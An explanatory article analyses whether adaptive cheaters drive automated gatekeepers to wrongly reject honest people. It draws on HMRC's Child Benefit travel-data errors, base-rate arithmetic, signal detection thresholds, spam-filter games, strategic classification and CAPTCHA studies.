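# Do adaptive attackers push automated gatekeepers to reject honest users?

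## What does it mean for a gatekeeper to reject honest users?

An automated gatekeeper is a system that decides whether to let a person, request or action through. Tax authorities use gatekeepers to screen benefit claims, email providers use them to stop spam, and AI companies use them to block harmful requests to their models. Some users try to cheat, and they change their methods once they learn what gives them away. This contest could make gatekeepers gradually stricter, until they reject many honest users.

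In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped paying Child Benefit to Tina Pearson, a single parent in east Yorkshire, saying she had moved to Spain. Child Benefit goes to people who live in the UK and are raising children. Pearson has no passport and has never been to Spain. She told The Detail, in *'Deeply troubling': 63% of parents wrongly targeted*, that she thought HMRC's letter was a scam and ignored it until the money failed to arrive. HMRC reinstated her benefit a week after she got in touch.

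In *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), the National Audit Office traced how such letters came about. HMRC sent claimants' details to the Home Office, the interior ministry, which matched them against airline passenger records and returned the names of people who seemed to have spent 12 weeks or more abroad. The records show who intended to fly, so a family that cancelled a trip could look like one that had left. A family that flew out and came home by ferry could also appear to be still abroad. Some records were attached to the wrong person, which may be what happened to Pearson. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not an automated process, made each decision to suspend a payment. But it had dropped an early check of payroll records, so those decisions relied more on the match. Simon Pilbrow, a Tesco employee who lost his payments after five days in Vienna, pointed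 out to The Detail that his payroll record would have shown where he lived.

The match with the travel records is an example of a detector, the part of a gatekeeper that scores how suspicious a case looks. The gatekeeper consists of the detector, the rules around it and the staff who act on its results. A threshold turns the score into a flag. Here the score was the length of the apparent absence, and the threshold was 12 weeks. Tightening means lowering the threshold or widening the rules so that the gatekeeper flags more cases. HMRC tightened when it dropped the payroll check, because people whom the check would have cleared now lost their payments.

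Pearson's case was a false positive, an honest case that the gatekeeper flags as dishonest. When the flag leads to a refusal, as it did for her, it is a wrongful rejection. The opposite mistake is a false negative, or miss, such as when a family emigrates and keeps collecting the money undetected. How often each mistake occurs depends partly on the base rate, the share of all cases that really are dishonest. The base rate is low for Child Benefit, where HMRC put fraud and error from all causes at 2.0% of spending in 2024–25. Most of that came from people who had not reported a change in their circumstances, many of whom were not really dishonest.

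### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its detector flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| All claims | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of all honest claims that the detector flags, which is 49,500 out of 990,000, or 5%. The share of wrong flags is the share of all flagged claims that are honest, which is 49,500 out of 58,500, or about 85%. The two figures differ so much because there are 99 honest claims for every fraudulent one, so even 5% of the honest claims far outnumber the 9,000 fraudulent claims that the detector flags.

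Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general relation. In the odds form that appears in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), it reads:

odds that a flagged claim is fraudulent = (detection rate ÷ false positive rate) × (base rate ÷ (1 − base rate))

In the example, the first factor is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, and the second is 1/99. Their product is 2/11, so the detector flags two fraudulent claimants for every eleven honest ones. A better detector would raise the first factor but could not change the second, which depends only on how common fraud is in the population. If 10% of the claims were fraudulent, the same detector would be wrong about a third of the people it flagged. At 0.1%, it would be wrong about 98% of them.

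People tend to overlook the second factor, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrated it with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then applied the same arithmetic to software that detects break-ins on a computer network, using a hypothetical network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which contain traces of an attack. If the software caught every attack and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would still be false. If it raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that people would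 then stop checking them.

HMRC's travel check provides real numbers for the same calculation. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC drew a random sample of 200,000 claimants and investigated 4,183 matches. It cleared 1,938 of those people, either through the payroll check or after an enquiry. So 46% of the flags were wrong, although the scheme had flagged only about 1% of the honest claimants in the sample. In the first full rollout, HMRC suspended 23,794 payments, and by April 2026 it had cleared 59% of the people affected. The figure had been 63% at the end of November 2025, which The Detail called the scheme's "error rate". HMRC's spokesman replied that the travel data allowed it to contact fewer than 2% of Child Benefit customers. Both figures can be right, because The Detail divided by the number of people whose payments were suspended and HMRC divided by the number of all Child Benefit customers.

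Published error rates often give the share of flags that were wrong. One example is the 93% that the Associated Press (2017) reported for MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud. A reader who took that number for a false positive rate would conclude that the system accused nearly every honest person it screened. Specialists also mix up the two rates. Axelsson defined the false alarm rate as the share of harmless events that set off an alarm, but on the next page used "50% false alarm rate" to mean that half of 100 alarms were wrong. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisited Axelsson's paper and argued that the field still had no clear idea of what a low false alarm rate was.

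The meaning of "positive" also varies between fields. In security research, a positive is a malicious case, so an innocent case that the detector flags is a false positive. In some research on lending and admissions, a positive is an applicant whom the system accepts, so an honest applicant whom it turns away is a false negative. Anyone comparing figures across the two fields has to check which convention applies.

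To count wrong flags, somebody also has to establish who was honest, and usually the gatekeeper does this itself. HMRC ended payments to people who did not answer its letters. If Pearson had never noticed the missing money, she would probably have been counted as a correct flag. The count of wrong flags can also be too high. During the first rollout, HMRC began letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The National Audit Office thought this had probably lowered the standard of evidence, so some of the 59% may not have been eligible.

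### What makes an attacker adaptive

None of this required anyone to outwit HMRC. The hypothesis concerns a different situation, in which the people the detector is looking for change their behaviour to pass it. Such people are called adaptive attackers.

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) distinguished changes caused by an adaptive attacker from the ordinary drift of data over time. Many detectors can cope with data that changes for reasons unrelated to the detector. With an adaptive attacker, the change is "a function of the classifier itself", because deploying the detector causes the data to shift.

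Email spam shows both kinds of change. *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett's account of the problem in the early 2000s, describes how advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" flooded inboxes in April 2003 and soon died away. This was drift, because the vocabulary of spam changed for a few weeks for reasons unrelated to filters. Senders also changed their messages in response to filters. When filters began to search for words such as "viagra", senders started writing "v.ia.g.ra", or splitting words with code that the reader's screen did not display. Filter makers responded by stripping out the stray marks before scanning and by counting them as further evidence of spam. Senders who knew that filters weighed the words in a message then padded theirs with ordinary English. Fawcett wrote that spammers have a strong interest in making spam and legitimate mail "indistinguishable".

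Success on those terms would reduce the separation between the scores of honest and dishonest cases. When the scores are far apart, a threshold between them makes few mistakes. As they come to overlap, any threshold either lets in more spam or blocks more honest mail.

However, the overlap is limited because disguising a message also has drawbacks for the attacker. Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the attacker. The attacker looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that bring the score below the threshold, and makes them only if that penalty is less than the value of getting through. A spammer will not alter an advertisement so much that it no longer sells the product. The more recent *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) models a defender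 who commits to a detector first and an attacker who studies it before responding, so the defender does best to plan for the most damaging response.

### The hypothesis as five claims

The idea that adaptive attackers drive gatekeepers to reject honest users is a chain of five claims, and evidence can support or break each of them separately:

1. Attackers adapt to the detector.
2. Honest and dishonest cases become harder to tell apart.
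3. The gatekeeper tightens.
4. It rejects more honest people.
5. Nothing corrects it.

The agency with a million claims shows why the second claim does not lead directly to the fourth. If fraudsters learn to imitate honest claimants, the detector might catch only 60% of them at the old threshold, down from 90%. It would then flag 6,000 frauds and miss 4,000. It would still flag 49,500 honest people, so the share of flags that are wrong would rise from 85% to 89% only because it catches fewer frauds. More honest people would be flagged only if the agency tried to restore its old catch rate. If it lowered the threshold until it caught 9,000 frauds again, and this raised the false positive rate to, say, 15%, it would flag 148,500 honest people. It could instead accept the extra fraud or look for better data.

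Email gives some reason to doubt that gatekeepers tighten automatically. Fawcett judged that blocking a legitimate message is usually far worse than letting spam through, since spam is slightly irritating and a lost message may be important. A filter maker who agrees has a reason to keep the threshold for blocking high even as more spam gets in. But some gatekeepers have tightened. In 2002 spammers gained the use of many unprotected mail servers in Asia, mostly in Korea and China, and some internet providers reacted by blocking all email from certain Asian countries. This supports the third and fourth claims, although the providers were reacting more to the volume of spam than to any new disguise. The blocking was also brief, which counts against the fifth claim.

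Once a gatekeeper lowers its threshold, the fourth claim follows almost automatically. Axelsson explained that the detection rate and the false alarm rate are linked. Unless the detector itself improves, treating more events as intrusions catches more intrusions but also misclassifies more harmless activity.

The fourth claim can also be true when the first three have played no part. HMRC dropped the payroll check for staffing reasons unrelated to attackers. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. A rise in wrongful rejections is therefore weak evidence for the hypothesis by itself. A record of why the gatekeeper became stricter, and of what the people trying to cheat it were doing beforehand, would be more useful.

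HMRC officials had believed that the appeals process could mitigate errors, according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*. But the pressure to correct them came from claimants' phone calls, press reports and members of parliament. Within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, HMRC had stopped opening new enquiries and brought back a simpler payroll check, which led to the automatic reinstatement of 5,327 payments. When it resumed enquiries in March 2026, it gave people at least a month to reply before suspending payments. All this depended on parents noticing that money was missing. If a filter deletes an honest email, the sender may never find out and so have no reason to complain.

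## Is it rational to reject more honest people when attackers get better at hiding?

Whether an agency should lower its threshold for rejecting people when fraudsters learn to look honest depends on how common fraud is and how much the agency loses from each kind of mistake. "Rational" here means only that the gatekeeper picks the threshold with the lowest expected loss to itself. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s to study how observers detect faint signals in noise, gives a formula for that threshold. Under this formula, some gatekeepers should reject more and more honest people as attackers improve, while others should reject slightly more for a while and then almost nobody.

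### The cheapest threshold

Suppose a detector gives every case a score. Honest people's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and attackers' scores follow a curve of the same shape with a mean of d, so d is the separation in standard deviations. At d = 3 the curves overlap only at their edges, and at d = 1 they overlap for most of their width. Attackers who learn to look honest push d towards 0. The agency with a million claims, which caught 90% of frauds while flagging 5% of honest claimants, had a separation of about 2.9.

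The gatekeeper should flag a case when letting it through would cost more, on average, than flagging it:

probability of an attacker × cost of a miss > probability of an honest person × cost of a false positive

Both probabilities depend on the score and on the base rate, p. Bayes' rule separates these two influences, and the condition becomes:

likelihood ratio > B, where B = ((1 − p) × cost of a false positive) ÷ (p × cost of a miss)

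The likelihood ratio is the number of times more common a score is among attackers than among honest people. For the two bell curves, a score of s has a likelihood ratio of e^(ds − d²/2), which increases with s. Taking logarithms and solving for s gives the threshold:

t = d/2 + ln(B)/d

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy derives the same formula for an observer deciding whether a signal is present. Dalvi and colleagues started from the same comparison of odds and losses when they built their spam filter.

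B is the average loss per case from blocking everyone, divided by the average loss per case from letting everyone through. A gatekeeper with no information about individuals should therefore let everyone in if B is above 1 and block everyone if B is below 1. When 1% of cases are fraudulent, B equals 1 if a miss causes 99 times as much loss as a false positive.

The first term of the formula, d/2, is the midpoint between the two curves, and it moves towards the honest scores as attackers improve. The second term shifts the threshold away from the midpoint. This shift grows as d shrinks, because a score that hardly distinguishes attackers from honest people should count for little compared with the base rate and the harm from each kind of error.

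People make this adjustment to some extent. Lynn and Barrett (2014), in *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory*, analysed an experiment in which participants earned or lost points for judging whether faces were angry. Those who were worse at telling the faces apart tended to use more extreme cut-offs, in whichever direction the points or the base rate favoured. The correlations were modest, at 0.26 when misses were heavily penalised and 0.48 when angry faces were rare, but participants whose cut-offs were closer to the best one for their ability earned more points. According to Landy, people typically move their cut-off in the right direction, but not far enough to match the formula.

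### Three ways of responding to the same attackers

The table applies the model to three gatekeepers as the separation falls from 3 to 1. One must catch 90% of attackers at every separation. The other two face a base rate of 1% and minimise a weighted sum of misses and false positives, but differ in how much more weight they give a miss. Each cell gives the share of honest people flagged, then the share of attackers caught.

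| Separation | Must catch 90% | Miss 20 times as costly | Miss 1,000 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 3 | 4% / 90% | 2.1% / 83% | 23% / 99% |
| d = 2 | 24% / 90% | 3.6% / 58% | 56% / 98% |
| d = 1 | 61% / 90% | 1.8% / 14% | 97% / 99.8% |

The gatekeeper with the 90% target behaves as the hypothesis predicts. Ninety per cent of a bell curve lies above a point 1.28 standard deviations below its mean, so the threshold has to be d − 1.28. As the attackers' curve moves towards the honest one, the threshold moves with it. If the curves coincided, the gatekeeper would have to flag 90% of everybody. By the same arithmetic, after the agency's catch rate fell to 60%, it would have to flag about 27% of honest claimants (about 266,000 people) to catch 90% of frauds again, rather than the 15% assumed in the earlier example.

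When a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, B is 4.95. As attackers get better at hiding and d shrinks, the false positive rate rises a little and then falls. It peaks where the two terms of the formula are equal, at d = √(2 ln B), or about 1.8. There the gatekeeper flags 3.7% of honest people, and because the threshold equals d, it catches half of the attackers. When d shrinks further, catching more attackers would produce too many false positives, so the best response is to flag fewer honest people and fewer attackers.

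When d falls to 1, the detector is nearly useless. If each false positive counts as one unit of loss, approving all million claims would lose 200,000 units. The best threshold reduces this to about 54,000 at d = 3, but only to about 191,000 at d = 1. Honest people are then less likely to be rejected than they were at the start, but most fraudsters get paid.

When a miss causes 1,000 times the loss of a false rejection, B is about 0.1 and its logarithm is negative, so both terms of the formula now lower the threshold as d shrinks. The gatekeeper ends up rejecting 97% of honest people because letting more attackers through would cause it a greater loss.

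Spam filters are far from this outcome. Dalvi and colleagues' experiments set the penalty for blocking a legitimate email at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the penalty for missing a spam message. A gatekeeper guarding against a rare disaster may well have a B below 1, which is one reason to build in a safety margin like the one in Anthropic's filters on its AI model Claude Fable 5.

### Catch rates and false positive budgets

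A gatekeeper can also fix its false positive rate in advance. If it allows itself to flag at most 5% of honest people, its threshold stays at 1.64 however well attackers hide, and its catch rate falls from 91% at d = 3 to 64% at d = 2 and 26% at d = 1. Better hiding then increases only misses, whereas under a fixed catch rate it increases only false positives.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates the tradeoff between catching spies and clearing loyal employees with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. The average scores of spies and loyal employees differ by about 1.8 standard deviations, a better separation than the council expected of a real polygraph. A threshold that catches eight spies also flags 1,598 loyal employees, while one that flags only 39 loyal employees misses eight spies. Countermeasures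 could make both options worse, because people can deliberately alter every bodily response that the polygraph measures.

Each rule implies a ratio of how bad it is to miss a spy to how bad it is to suspect a loyal employee, and we can solve the formula for that ratio. Choosing to catch eight of the ten spies makes sense only if a miss is roughly 900 times as bad as a false suspicion. Choosing to flag 39 people implies a ratio of about 40.

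By the same calculation, a fixed catch rate gives misses more weight as d falls. With a base rate of 1%, a 90% target implies that one miss is as bad as about 50 false positives at d = 3. That number rises to about 170 at d = 2 and 220 at d = 1, even though nobody has decided that fraud matters four times as much as before. This happens because the target doesn't depend on how many honest people the gatekeeper must reject to meet it.

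American security agencies mostly seem to have kept false positives low. The National Research Council reported that 3% of the 8,784 people who took one type of Defense Department polygraph gave significant responses or provided substantive information. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow, the FBI tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1% had results it could not resolve. The council concluded that most serious spies would pass tests run this way. The agencies therefore resemble the gatekeeper that largely stops flagging, although the council called its evidence on how they set their thresholds anecdotal. They also had another reason to keep testing, since a test that rarely catches anyone may still frighten some people into confessing or deter them from spying.

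### When attacks become more common

Attackers can also become more numerous without getting better at hiding. This raises p and leaves d unchanged, and it always makes the best threshold stricter, so more honest people are flagged. If d is 2 and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false positive, the gatekeeper should flag about 0.2% of honest people when 0.1% of cases are attacks, 3.6% when 1% are, and 27% when 10% are.

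As the base rate rises from 1% to 10%, the share of flags that are wrong falls from 86% to 73%, but the number of honest people flagged per million cases rises from about 36,000 to 247,000. It would be true to report that the gatekeeper's flags had become more reliable, even though it was turning away about seven times as many honest people.

A wave of attacks can also change how the gatekeeper should respond to better disguises. With these costs, B drops below 1 once the base rate passes 4.8%. As attackers become harder to recognise, a gatekeeper facing a base rate below that level should eventually stop flagging, and one facing a higher rate should eventually block everybody. Explaining why a real gatekeeper tightened therefore requires knowing whether attacks became more common or better hidden. The gatekeeper's estimate of the base rate also matters, because an overestimate will make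 it tighten just as a real wave would.

Some birds face a similar decision when cuckoos or cowbirds lay eggs in their nests. A bird that throws out a suspicious egg may lose one of its own. The model in *Host learning selects for the coevolution of greater egg mimicry* predicts that hosts reject more readily as parasites become more numerous. In an experiment from the same paper, American robins that had first found a cowbird-like egg in the nest later rejected a deep blue model egg in 18 of 23 cases, compared with 9 of 20 for robins that had first found a robin-like egg.

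Near-perfect mimicry can instead lead a gatekeeper to reject less. *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* describes warblers that rejected most poor imitations but accepted every egg from another warbler, even before they had laid any of their own. One explanation is that, when a bird is very unsure, rejecting its own egg would be worse than raising a cuckoo. Alternatively, the warblers may simply compare eggs with a remembered template, without weighing the two outcomes.

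### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the attackers' scores as fixed, but a detector can learn to recognise the disguise. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam messages. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, an ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked two legitimate ones. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 innocent words to each message, the filter missed all 481 but still blocked only two legitimate emails, so the attack by itself did honest senders no harm.

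The researchers then gave the filter a model of how the spammer chose those words. It missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail. The attack had made honest senders slightly safer, because spammers usually disguise a message when they can, so one that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be innocent than it was before.

This shows that adaptation need not hurt honest users, but the conditions favoured the filter. It knew the spammer's costs and methods, and the spammer did not expect it to adapt. Against a spammer who replaced words with synonyms, the improved filter still missed 164 messages. Over many rounds, the contest never settled. Words that made a message look innocent in one round looked suspicious in the next, then innocent again once spammers stopped using them.

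Disguise may also be too expensive for d to fall very far. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton simulated attackers who could alter six attributes of their cases. In one version, a false positive counted as ten times worse than a miss, and disguise didn't reduce the attackers' profit. The share of bad cases that got through rose from 61% to 98%, and the detector's best strategy was to "pass most of the instances, good and bad alike". When each alteration reduced the attackers' profit, they gained almost nothing from disguise and barely tried it. The researchers advised choosing attributes that are expensive to fake, such as the internet address that an email comes from.

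Attackers can also exploit a fixed threshold by staying just below it. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let both sides adapt fully and found that the defender has to choose its threshold partly at random. The attacker imitates only the kinds of normal behaviour that bring the largest rewards. Honest people who behave in these ways therefore face most of the risk of wrongful rejection, and two who behave identically may get different answers because the threshold is partly random.

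The assumption that both bell curves have the same width also matters. Landy shows that if attackers' scores vary more than honest people's, the best rule has two cut-offs, because very low scores are also more common among attackers, so a claim can be suspicious because it looks too clean. *Classification in Equilibrium* (2025) shows that when people can cheat by partly imitating what the gatekeeper rewards, the best rule has at most two cut-offs and may accept only the people in the middle. When the best rule has two cut-offs, it makes little sense to talk of lowering a single threshold.

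A gatekeeper can also look for new information. If a second signal is independent of the first, their combined separation is the square root of the sum of their squared separations. Adding a signal with a separation of 2 to one that has fallen to 1 gives 2.24. A gatekeeper that must catch 90% of attackers could then flag 17% of honest people instead of 61%. HMRC's payroll check was such a signal, and it would have been hard for a fraudster to fake. The benefit lasts only until attackers learn to imitate the new signal, and the gatekeeper has to pay to collect it. Honest people may also have to do extra work, such as gathering documents, a burden that researchers study under the name strategic classification.

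The formula's most serious omission is who bears the harm of a mistake. It includes only the harm that the gatekeeper takes into account, but a wrongly rejected person usually bears most of the harm. Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false positive, but the gatekeeper counts only a tenth of the harm from a false positive. It will then act as though the ratio were 200. With a base rate of 1%, its false positive rate rises from 10% at d = 3 to 26% at d = 2 and 58% at d = 1. If it counted all the harm, these rates would be 2.1%, 3.6% and 1.8%.

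Some of the harm from rejecting honest people falls on the gatekeeper. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left the officers effectively suspended, some for years. The National Research Council cites an official review that described the effect on morale at the agency as devastating. The CIA lost the labour and goodwill of its own officers, whereas an agency that rejects a stranger's claim loses neither.

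## Who pays when detectors and attackers adapt to each other?

A stricter gatekeeper can hurt honest people even if it accepts them, because they may have to spend time or money to pass. Strategic classification treats screening as a game between a gatekeeper and its applicants. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a school board that wants to admit promising pupils. The number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school, but if the board counted books, parents could buy books that nobody would read.

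In the game, the gatekeeper moves first by publishing its rule. Applicants then decide whether to alter their features, at some cost. The gatekeeper applies its rule to the altered features, but its decision is correct only if it suits the original ones. Hardt and colleagues counted acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so being accepted rather than rejected is worth 2, and no applicant will make changes that cost more than that. Knowing this, the gatekeeper can predict how applicants will respond to each possible rule and choose the one that will be most accurate after they respond.

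Hardt and colleagues have the gatekeeper publish its rule, because secret rules can leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. In their test on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, a rule that anticipated gaming was more accurate than a standard one, even when spammers gamed only a little and the researchers had misjudged how difficult gaming was.

### A pass mark that rises from 60 to 80

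Suppose a gatekeeper scores applicants from 0 to 100, and those whose unaltered score is at least 60 deserve acceptance. Raising the pass mark makes the gatekeeper stricter, whereas raising a threshold for suspicion would make it more lenient. Each point an applicant adds to their score lowers their payoff by 0.1, and acceptance raises it by 2. Any applicant, deserving or not, can therefore add up to 20 points to gain acceptance without ending up worse off.

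Suppose each extra point costs an applicant 0.1 and acceptance is worth 2. If the pass mark is 60, undeserving applicants who score between 40 and 59 can buy their way in. Raising the mark to 80 keeps them all out, because even someone with 59 points would have to spend 2.1. But honest applicants with 60 to 79 points must then spend too, from 0.1 for someone at 79 up to the full value of acceptance for someone at 60.

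The table shows four possible pass marks, assuming that applicants' true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that people who would just break even go ahead. The last column gives the social burden, which is the expected cost of getting accepted for people who deserve it.

| Pass mark | Wrongly accepted (share of all applicants) | Wrongly rejected (share of all applicants) | Social burden |
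|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 70 | 10% | 0% | 0.125 |
| 80 | 0% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 90 | 0% | 10% | 1.125 |

At a pass mark of 80, the gatekeeper makes no mistakes. An auditor who checked only its error rates would miss that half of the deserving applicants now have to pay.

Applicants' total spending on gaming is the same at every pass mark in the table, but raising the mark from 60 to 80 shifts all of it from undeserving applicants to deserving ones. The undeserving spend an average of 1 each to get in at 60, but nothing at 80, because they can no longer succeed. At that mark, the deserving spend an average of 1 each.

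### The trade-off between accuracy and social burden

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019), Milli, Miller and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the social burden must rise if a gatekeeper becomes more accurate than it would be if it ignored gaming.

The proof relies on the outcome likelihood, the probability that a person with given features deserves acceptance. Milli and colleagues assumed that looking more deserving always takes effort or money, that larger improvements take more, and that looking less deserving takes neither. They also assumed that applicants know the rule and respond in whatever way is best for them, and that everyone has some chance of being deserving.

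The argument has three steps:

1. Applicants take the cheapest way in, so a complicated rule is only as strict as its most lenient point. Every rule therefore has the same effect as some pass mark on the outcome likelihood.
2. Without gaming, the most accurate pass mark is 50%, which accepts everyone who is more likely than not to deserve it. Gaming lets in people from below that mark. Lowering it would let in even more of them, so the gatekeeper can gain accuracy only by raising it.
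3. A higher mark costs more to reach for everyone who starts below it. Some of these people are deserving, so the social burden rises.

Raising the mark beyond a certain point lowers accuracy, because the gatekeeper turns away too many deserving people, while the burden keeps rising. In the example that point is 80, so only marks between 60 and 80 are worth considering. Earlier research had mostly recommended the most accurate mark. Milli and colleagues argued that a gatekeeper should often choose one between the two ends of this range, for instance when an aid organisation is deciding whom to help after a natural disaster. In the example, raising the mark from 60 to 70 prevents half of the wrongful acceptances, at a quarter of the burden needed to prevent them all.

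The theorem is limited by its assumption that how hard it is to look deserving depends only on the outcome likelihoods a person starts and ends with. This rules out evidence that honest people already have and cheats would struggle to fake, such as the payroll records that HMRC stopped checking. A gatekeeper that adds such evidence can become more accurate while reducing the burden. The trade-off applies when a gatekeeper uses the same evidence more strictly.

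The game also assumes that everyone wants to be accepted, whereas some attackers set out to make a filter reject honest traffic.

### When some people pay more than others

Now suppose some applicants pay 0.2 for each point instead of 0.1. They can afford to add only 10 points, so when the pass mark rises to 80, the gatekeeper rejects those with 60 to 69 points even though they deserve to pass. Those with 70 to 79 points get in, but pay twice as much as other applicants with the same score.

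Milli and colleagues proved that the gap between two groups' burdens never shrinks as the pass mark rises, provided that one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's and the deserving members of both groups have the same scores. In the example, the gap grows from 0.125 at a pass mark of 70 to 0.5 at 80.

Acceptance rates can hide this gap. At 70, every deserving applicant in both groups gets in, but the social burden is 0.25 for the high-cost group and 0.125 for the other. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) makes the general point that accepting equal shares of the deserving people in each group does not guarantee that they bear similar burdens.

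A group can also be at a disadvantage because its deserving members start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. They assumed, without measuring it, that every point was equally hard to gain. Under that assumption, raising the pass mark for a loan widened the gap in burden between the two groups.

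Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, studied a gatekeeper that must apply one rule to two groups, one of which can raise its scores at lower cost. They had in mind cases such as the SAT, an American college admissions test for which richer families can buy coaching. In the example, the perfect pass mark would be 80 if raising a score cost everyone 0.1 per point, and 70 if it cost everyone 0.2. With both groups present, no mark is right for everyone. At 75, the gatekeeper accepts undeserving low-cost applicants whose true scores are 55 to 59 and rejects deserving high-cost applicants whose true scores are 60 to 64. Hu and colleagues proved that with every pass mark worth choosing, all the wrongful acceptances are in the low-cost group and all the wrongful rejections are in the high-cost group.

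The gatekeeper's best cutoff depends on how quickly it gets harder to raise a score. Hu and colleagues worked out a case with two groups of equal size, evenly spread scores and equal penalties for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting someone. In this case, if each extra point is harder to gain than the last, the gatekeeper makes the fewest mistakes at the strictest cutoff worth choosing. Its only mistakes are then rejections of deserving people in the group that finds it harder to raise its scores.

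Subsidising the high-cost group can backfire. Suppose the gatekeeper wants above all to avoid wrongful rejections, so it sets the pass mark at 70. A subsidy then halves the high-cost group's cost to 0.1 per point, which lets the gatekeeper raise the mark to 80 without rejecting anyone who deserves to pass. An applicant from that group with 65 points used to need five more at 0.2 each, costing 1, but now needs fifteen at 0.1 each, costing 1.5. No one in either group is better off, and many people are worse off. The gatekeeper gains if the subsidy is cheap enough. In the model studied by Hu and colleagues, subsidies can have this effect, but in other cases they reduce the harm to the disadvantaged group.

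### Keeping part of the rule secret

A gatekeeper may be able to reduce the trade-off by telling applicants only part of its rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. A candidate who is good at only one has to prepare for both to be sure of passing, which may not be worth the effort. Someone who is already good at both needs little extra preparation.

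In one model, the gatekeeper publishes several possible rules and secretly commits to one. Applicants are cautious, so they alter their features only if doing so would let them pass under every rule. On simulated data, a rule that ignored gaming was 62.9% accurate once applicants had responded to it, and the best fully public rule was 88.4% accurate. With three possible rules, accuracy rose to 99.2% and the social burden was lower than under the public rule.

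This shows that the trade-off doesn't apply to all gatekeeping. It is consistent with Milli and colleagues' theorem, because the difficulty of gaming in the new model depends on how far people have to change several features at once.

More secrecy is not always better. If the gatekeeper adds possible rules to the list but keeps using the same rule, the burden can only stay the same or rise. It can fall only if the gatekeeper also chooses a better rule to go with the list. In another simulation, the burden fell at first as the number of possible rules grew, then rose moderately.

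Hiding only the pass mark helps less. In the earlier example, the gatekeeper could announce only that the mark is between 60 and 80, then use 60. Undeserving applicants would stay away, but cautious honest ones with 60 to 79 points would still spend resources to reach 80.

*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) raises a different objection to pass marks by showing that any fixed threshold violates the principle of treating similar people similarly. For example, if the pass mark is 80 and applicants can raise their scores by at most 20 points, an applicant who starts with 60 can pass but one who starts with 59 cannot.

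### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, are a real example of the high-cost and low-cost groups, and the attackers are often the low-cost group. The first CAPTCHAs asked people to type out distorted letters. By 2014, bots could read these with over 99% accuracy, and websites had begun to add picture puzzles, sliders and checks on how visitors behave.

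For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs in total and compared the results with the best attacks published by others.

| Type of CAPTCHA | Human time (seconds) | Human accuracy | Bot time (seconds) | Bot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
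| reCAPTCHA pictures | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCAPTCHA pictures | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The bots were at least as accurate as people wherever the researchers could compare them, and usually faster. The human accuracy figures are rough. For distorted text, they measure how often participants agreed, which rose by about 20 percentage points on average when capitalization was ignored. For the checkbox, they appear to be the share of people Google let through without a picture puzzle. The bot results came from laboratory attacks, and a real website may detect other signs of automation.

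Even so, making these puzzles harder seems a poor way to keep bots out. Human accuracy fell from 81% to 71% on hCAPTCHA's difficult setting. Attackers who lack a good bot can also pay people to solve the puzzles.

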